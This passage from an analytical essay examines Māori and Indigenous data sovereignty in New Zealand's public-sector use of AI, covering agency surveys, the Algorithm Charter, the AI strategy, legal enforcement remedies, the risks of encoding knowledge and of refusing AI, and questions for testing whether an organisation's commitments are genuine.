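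Taiuru's research is better evidence of what agencies do. He used freedom of information law to question 39 public bodies, including 31 government departments and the police.

| Subject | What the 39 bodies reported |
|---|---|
| Definition of Māori data | 16 had none |
| Staff for Māori data | 28 had none; nine had the equivalent of 47.5 full-time staff between them, 15 of these in one body; two did not answer |
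| Data strategy or policy | 24 had one, three were developing one, 11 had none, one withheld the answer |
| Māori and Te Tiriti rights | 16 of the 24 strategies recognised them |

He found no local council that had implemented a Māori data framework. In 2024 none of the government's research institutes had done so either, though one had a draft by 2025.

The notice for a later webinar by Taiuru, ARANZ's *A practical framework for implementing Māori AI and Data Governance and Sovereignty* (2026), states that most agencies lack a working definition of Māori data. His slides do not quite support that, since they list only 16 of 39 agencies (41 per cent) without a definition. The total reaches a majority, 21 of 39 (54 per cent), only if it also includes three bodies that defer to the national statistics agency, which has no set definition, and two that rely on an outdated document.

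A definition settles little. Te Puni Kōkiri told a requester in January 2025 that its working definition covers digital information "about, from or connected to Māori", including information about places and the environment. Nearly every national dataset contains such information, so officials still need rules for handling it.

The slides also show that agencies use the available frameworks loosely. Only three bodies referred to Te Kāhui Raraunga's model or were trying to use it, and one of these considered it largely inapplicable. Seven mentioned Te Tiriti in their strategies without giving details. Taiuru argues that researchers led the best-known frameworks without enough accountability to communities, and that government agencies do better when they fit Māori requirements into their existing data rules. He promotes his own framework, so he has an interest in this argument, but the low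 uptake is consistent with it.

Where an agency stores its data is a less reliable sign of sincerity. Eleven bodies kept most of their data only in Australia, and three kept it only in New Zealand. But Taiuru checked 85 iwi web domains and found that 62 iwi hosted both their websites and their email overseas, including membership databases. Local hosting can be expensive or inconvenient even for people who care about it. This doesn't excuse the agencies, because unlike an iwi that stores its own data in Sydney, they are making the choice for other people.

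*Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand* (West, 2025) reviews existing frameworks and tools but does not survey agencies. West concludes that uptake is voluntary and depends on the organisations that already control the data, so their commitments risk remaining "symbolic rather than substantive". One of her examples is an audit by Sterling and colleagues of NZ COVID Tracer, the government's contact-tracing app. They derived 24 criteria from Te Kāhui Raraunga's model and found that the app met seven, partly met eight and failed nine. The app came out in 2020 and the model in 2023, so the app's designers could not have worked to those criteria. The audit is more useful for showing that the principles can be turned into a test that a real system can fail.

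West also describes a framework, Ngā Tikanga Paihere, that falls somewhere between gesture and authority. Māori researchers and the statistics agency developed it for people who use the Integrated Data Infrastructure, a research database that links government records about individuals. It prompts researchers to consider what their work could mean for Māori, which might well improve the projects of those who are careful. But it does not give Māori control over access, so it could not stop a careless project.

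### The Algorithm Charter's record

Public agencies have been signing New Zealand's Algorithm Charter since 2020. *Lessons learned one year on*, a review of the first year by the consultancy Taylor Fry, found "almost universal support" among 27 signatories. This support is not surprising, because the charter is voluntary and has no independent overseer.

Taiuru questioned 39 bodies, 20 of which had signed. He reports figures for the signatories' data governance plans, and subtracting these from his totals gives a rough comparison with the 19 that had not signed.

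| Data governance plan | Signed (20) | Had not signed (19) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises Māori | 9 (45%) | 7 (37%) |
| Does not recognise Māori | 6 (30%) | 2 (11%) |
| Absent, unfinished or withheld | 5 (25%) | 10 (53%) |

Signatories were more likely to have a plan, but that may be because well-organised agencies were more likely to sign. The gap between 45 and 37 per cent amounts to one or two agencies, too few to show that signing made signatories more likely to recognise Māori in their plans.

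Taiuru (2025), in *My View*, calls the charter "overly tokenistic". He notes that people later accused several signatories, including the police, the prison service and the Ministry of Social Development, of discriminating against Māori and other minorities. These accusations don't establish that the agencies discriminated, and some of the agencies might have faced the same complaints without the charter. Signatories promise a channel for challenging or appealing decisions informed by algorithms, but each agency provides its own.

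The government later promised to strengthen the charter through shared tools and support. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that assesses such promises, rated this one low for ambition and moderate for early results. The charter does give critics something to measure agencies against. Five signatories had publicly promised to do better, so Taiuru could point out that they had no data governance plan.

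### The AI strategy and the guidance for officials

New Zealand published its first national AI strategy in July 2025. Victoria University of Wellington's *New AI strategy is long on ‘economic opportunity’* (2025) criticises it for not mentioning Te Tiriti. The article warns that systems designed and trained for other populations could disadvantage Māori if agencies import them for healthcare or justice without oversight.

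Taiuru noticed the omission too, but he told the Science Media Centre that the strategy documents contain "tens of references" to Māori, Māori data and tikanga. A government can mention Māori many times as a group to consider without acknowledging a duty to them. The seven data strategies that mention Te Tiriti without details show that adding the words would not have fixed this by itself, but doing so would at least have alerted officials and suppliers to an obligation they could look up.

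The guidance on generative AI for public servants covers Māori data, but in gentle language. The New Zealand Government recommends that agencies explore opportunities for regular engagement with iwi and, "where sensible, shared decision-making", with the agency deciding what is sensible. In one scenario, an official wants to use a public chatbot to prepare a presentation about Māori. The official should find out whether the information is Māori data, check the chatbot's terms and ask for advice, and if still unsure, "should consider not using the system".

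An official could follow all of this and still paste in a hapū's data without asking the hapū. According to the same guidance, there can be little control over where Indigenous data goes once someone enters it in a public system. A firm rule would therefore make more sense, such as keeping Māori data out of public chatbots unless the authority holder has agreed.

Firmer wording is easy to write. A sample policy in Taiuru's slides bars tapu knowledge, including genealogies and photographs of the dead, from generative AI, and requires the knowledge holder's permission before anyone trains a model on Māori knowledge. An organisation could still ignore such a policy, but it could not then claim to be complying.

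Taiuru is more optimistic about the public service's AI framework of early 2025, which is also non-binding. He thinks an opt-in approach is best for now because existing laws apply and the framework refers to the Treaty. He may be right that a badly drafted AI Act would do harm. But his own figures on the charter are a reason to doubt that agencies will do much with another voluntary document.

### Sill's enforcement gap

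The New Zealand evidence fits a more general argument. In *Indigenous Data Sovereignty: From Recognition to Enforcement*, Sill (2026) argues that the problem is one of public law, although people usually treat it as one of ethics or system design. Legal institutions recognise Indigenous sovereignty but leave practical authority over data with agencies, researchers, platforms and cloud providers, which he calls an enforcement gap.

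Sill calls the rules that produce the gap *datum nullius*, after *terra nullius* ("land belonging to no one"), the doctrine by which colonisers treated inhabited land as free to take. Under *datum nullius*, institutions treat Indigenous knowledge as available for use even though a people claims jurisdiction over it. The university that held the Havasupai blood samples behaved in roughly this way. Its researchers used the blood for something else without first going back to the tribe, though the university did not deny that the tribe existed or governed itself.

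Sill, who writes mainly about the United States, evaluates three remedies:

- Tribal law. For example, a tribe's data code could require a permit before anyone used its clinic's records to train a model.
- Enforceable agreements. A state health department that wanted the records could sign a contract with the tribe that set limits and penalties.
- Reviewable procedures. The department would have to record how it decided to use the records, so that the tribe could challenge the decision before someone with power to overturn it.

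In his account, OCAP and CARE are evidence of how Indigenous peoples govern, not just voluntary ethics. Courts and agencies can use that evidence when they interpret a law, write a contract or choose a remedy.

The main weakness is that US courts have barely tested tribal authority over data. Ulbricht notes that there is no established federal case law on it and that existing cases on tribal sovereignty are complex and contradictory. A tribe that relied on its data code against a distant AI company could lose and set a bad precedent. *Proactive Solutions in Implementing Tribal Digital Sovereignty* argues instead that delay lets outsiders build up legal and economic advantages that are hard to undo. Like Sill, it recommends tribal codes and contracts. It also recommends agreements over network infrastructure and requiring companies that operate digitally in tribal territory to register there.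 Contracts are probably the safest place to start because they depend least on unsettled law.

Outside the United States the first remedy may not exist. Iwi, for example, have to rely on agreements and on challenges to official decisions.

Sill gives technical controls a supporting role, and only where they carry out legal duties. This is a good answer to an agency that installs an access gate and keeps the power to remove it, but it undervalues controls that a community holds itself. Te Hiku Media, for example, keeps its recordings on its own server, so it can refuse to hand one over whatever a court might decide about its licence.

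### How encoding can do harm

Even well-meant encoding can cause harm. One worry is that it freezes living custom, and *If It Don’t Talk, It’s Not Whakapapa Data* (Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai, 2026) suggests how. The study held two gatherings with 23 members of Ngāti Tiipa, a Waikato hapū, and asked which digital material counted as whakapapa (genealogical) data. The answer was simple for some material, such as birth certificates, but for other material it depended on who was looking.

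The group read a coroner's file from the mid-twentieth century. One participant recognised from the surnames and ages that several people in the file were siblings. A younger participant then asked whether another person in the file was the sister of an elderly woman in the room, and she was. A clerk who classified the file before that meeting would have seen only a list of names. The group also discussed a supermarket's trial of facial recognition and moko kauae, the chin tattoos that some Māori women wear. Participants regarded an image of a moko kauae as whakapapa data because of the family story that goes with it, and one said that without a story it is "just a tattoo".

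A label fixed when a file enters an archive will miss cases like these. This is an argument against permanent labels more than against encoding itself. A system could send a file to the hapū to review its class whenever someone links it to new information, though it would still depend on people who know the stories.

Encoding can also shut Indigenous people out of their own knowledge. Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai note that genealogical data can help people separated from their families by adoption to find their relatives. Suppose a system releases an iwi's genealogies only to registered members. Someone adopted as a baby may need those genealogies to prove descent and register, but the system would withhold them until that person had registered. Before the internet, an adoptee would probably have visited the kaitiaki who kept the family's whakapapa book. A system should send the request to that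 kaitiaki's successor.

That solution adds to the burden on a small number of experts. Taiuru uses the term "cultural taxation", which usually means extra work, often unpaid, that institutions expect of people because of their background. If each of the 39 bodies in his survey sent one Māori panel two questions a week, and each question took half an hour, the panel would need about 2,000 hours a year, roughly a full-time job, not counting questions from councils or companies. Paying the panel is the usual remedy and a good one, but it would not quickly increase the number of people who know both tikanga and databases.

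The last worry is that encoding makes outsiders look trustworthy. Customers may stop questioning a company that displays TK Labels or quotes the CARE principles, and community members may not be in a position to object. *Storying Māori data sovereignty* reports that universities, companies and the government had made commitments on data sovereignty, yet many Māori whom West met in daily life did not know what it was.

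### Is partial protection better than none?

The case for accepting imperfect measures is strong, because a people that waits for a finished system has nothing to improve. Few of the tools that Indigenous peoples now use began as complete systems. According to West, iwi used aggregated vaccination rates on Te Whata during the pandemic to direct their outreach to particular neighbourhoods, although most of the platform's data comes from government agencies. Whakauae's *Te Pā Raraunga and Māori Data Sovereignty Special* (2026) announces a journal issue to which Whakauae contributed, so its claim that the nine articles document "substantial progress" in practice is not an independent assessment. One of the articles describes a data governance model that Whakauae's researchers built for the iwi Ngāti Hauiti and are still developing.

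A partial safeguard can leave a community worse off if it encourages agencies to use more data. Suppose a safeguard stops 40 per cent of improper releases. If an agency would have made 100 without it, 60 now get through. But if managers feel safer and put twice as much data into AI systems, 120 get through. In general, a safeguard that stops a share *s* of improper releases does net harm once use grows by more than a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), or about 1.67 here. So a community might reasonably accept a weak safeguard on data that an agency already uses, but reject it when the agency offers it as a reason to use more.

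It also matters whether a partial measure makes a stronger one harder to get. Te Tumu Paeroa, which administers land for Māori owners, agreed in 2024 to become an anchor tenant of Microsoft's data centres in New Zealand. Taiuru includes the arrangement in a list of frameworks designed with Māori communities. West sees it as a step towards local storage but doubts that it amounts to sovereignty while a foreign company controls the infrastructure. Both assessments are reasonable. Te Tumu Paeroa has gained something and given up little if it can afford to move its data elsewhere, but otherwise it has replaced one form of dependence with another.

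### The case for refusal

Some Indigenous people think they should keep their data away from AI companies altogether. The 12 data rights that the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2023 include a right to refuse certain uses. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reported in November on a workshop by the technologist Amber Craig, who compares data companies' conduct with the Doctrine of Discovery, under which European powers claimed lands that other peoples already lived on. Surveyors mapped Māori land before others took it, and she sees the same sequence with data: companies collect it, the value goes overseas, and then the companies sell Māori knowledge back to Māori.

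The argument is stronger because data is hard to remove from a trained model. If a community cannot reverse a decision to share its data and the other side offers no enforceable promise, refusing is the cautious choice.

Refusal can also do harm. If a speech recogniser has no recordings of a language, its speakers may get no captions, and a clinic that rejects an AI tool may lose a useful one. Judith Collins, then the responsible minister, wrote in a 2024 Cabinet paper that the Data Iwi Leaders Group seemed to accept that the danger for Māori was being left outside AI's benefits. Taiuru, who quotes the passage, objects that the group speaks for a minority and that other research suggests the opposite. A minister's summary of a meeting is weak evidence of what iwi leaders think, but the concern is serious.

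Separating refusal to supply data from refusal to use AI resolves much of the disagreement. A hapū could keep its interviews out of every commercial model while its members used a chatbot to write letters. Craig's own plans involve technology. People at Papawai Marae are considering how to bring back data about their land and water and host it on their own land.

Complete refusal is also a legitimate choice, and a developer who offers a community ten privacy settings but no way to refuse has not given it authority. But refusal works only against those who are obliged to respect it, so it needs enforcement as much as consent does. A hapū that refuses to use AI does not thereby stop a ministry from running an agent over the health records of the hapū's members.

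### Five questions to ask

The evidence suggests some questions to ask any organisation that claims to have encoded Indigenous authority. The answers below are for the ministry's agent and the hapū's interviews.

| Question | Answer that suggests a gesture | Answer that suggests substance |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rule? | The ministry, after taking advice | The hapū's data council, with a deadline for the ministry to apply the change |
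| Who can stop the system? | The manager who bought it | The council can cut off the agent's access to the interviews without the ministry's consent |
| Who sees the logs? | The vendor | The council, in a form it can search |
| Who benefits? | The vendor, which gets a better product | The hapū, which gets something it asked for before the work began |
| What follows a breach? | The ministry reviews its processes | Access ends, and a penalty in the agreement applies |

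The public service guidance does badly on these questions because it leaves the first two decisions to agencies and sets no penalty. An honest organisation may also have a weak answer to one of them. For instance, a small archive with good relations might have no searchable logs, which is a fault to fix rather than evidence of bad faith. But if the hapū can neither change the rule nor stop the system, good answers to the other three questions do not make up for that.

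The question about benefit is the hardest for outsiders to answer. West found little research on what Māori communities consider a fair return for their data, and expects some to want money and others to prefer better healthcare or schooling. A developer who says a system "benefits Māori" without asking the hapū has decided on the hapū's behalf what counts as a benefit.

It is easy to leave breaches out of an agreement, because raising the subject at the start of a partnership can seem rude. Malloy wants a data sovereignty plan for every AI system that uses Native data or significantly affects tribal nations. Tribes would help develop the plan, which would set out who can access the data, where and for how long it will be stored, whether vendors may use it, and what happens if someone violates the terms.

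An organisation that knows the questions can write down the right answers, so the hapū should also ask for examples, such as when an Indigenous body last refused something and what the organisation did next. If nobody has ever refused, the organisation may have behaved well, or people may have thought refusing was pointless. The council can find out whether refusing works by holding a drill. On an ordinary weekday, it tells the ministry to cut off the agent's access to the 62 interviews, then measures how long that takes and checks whether the agent can still quote them.
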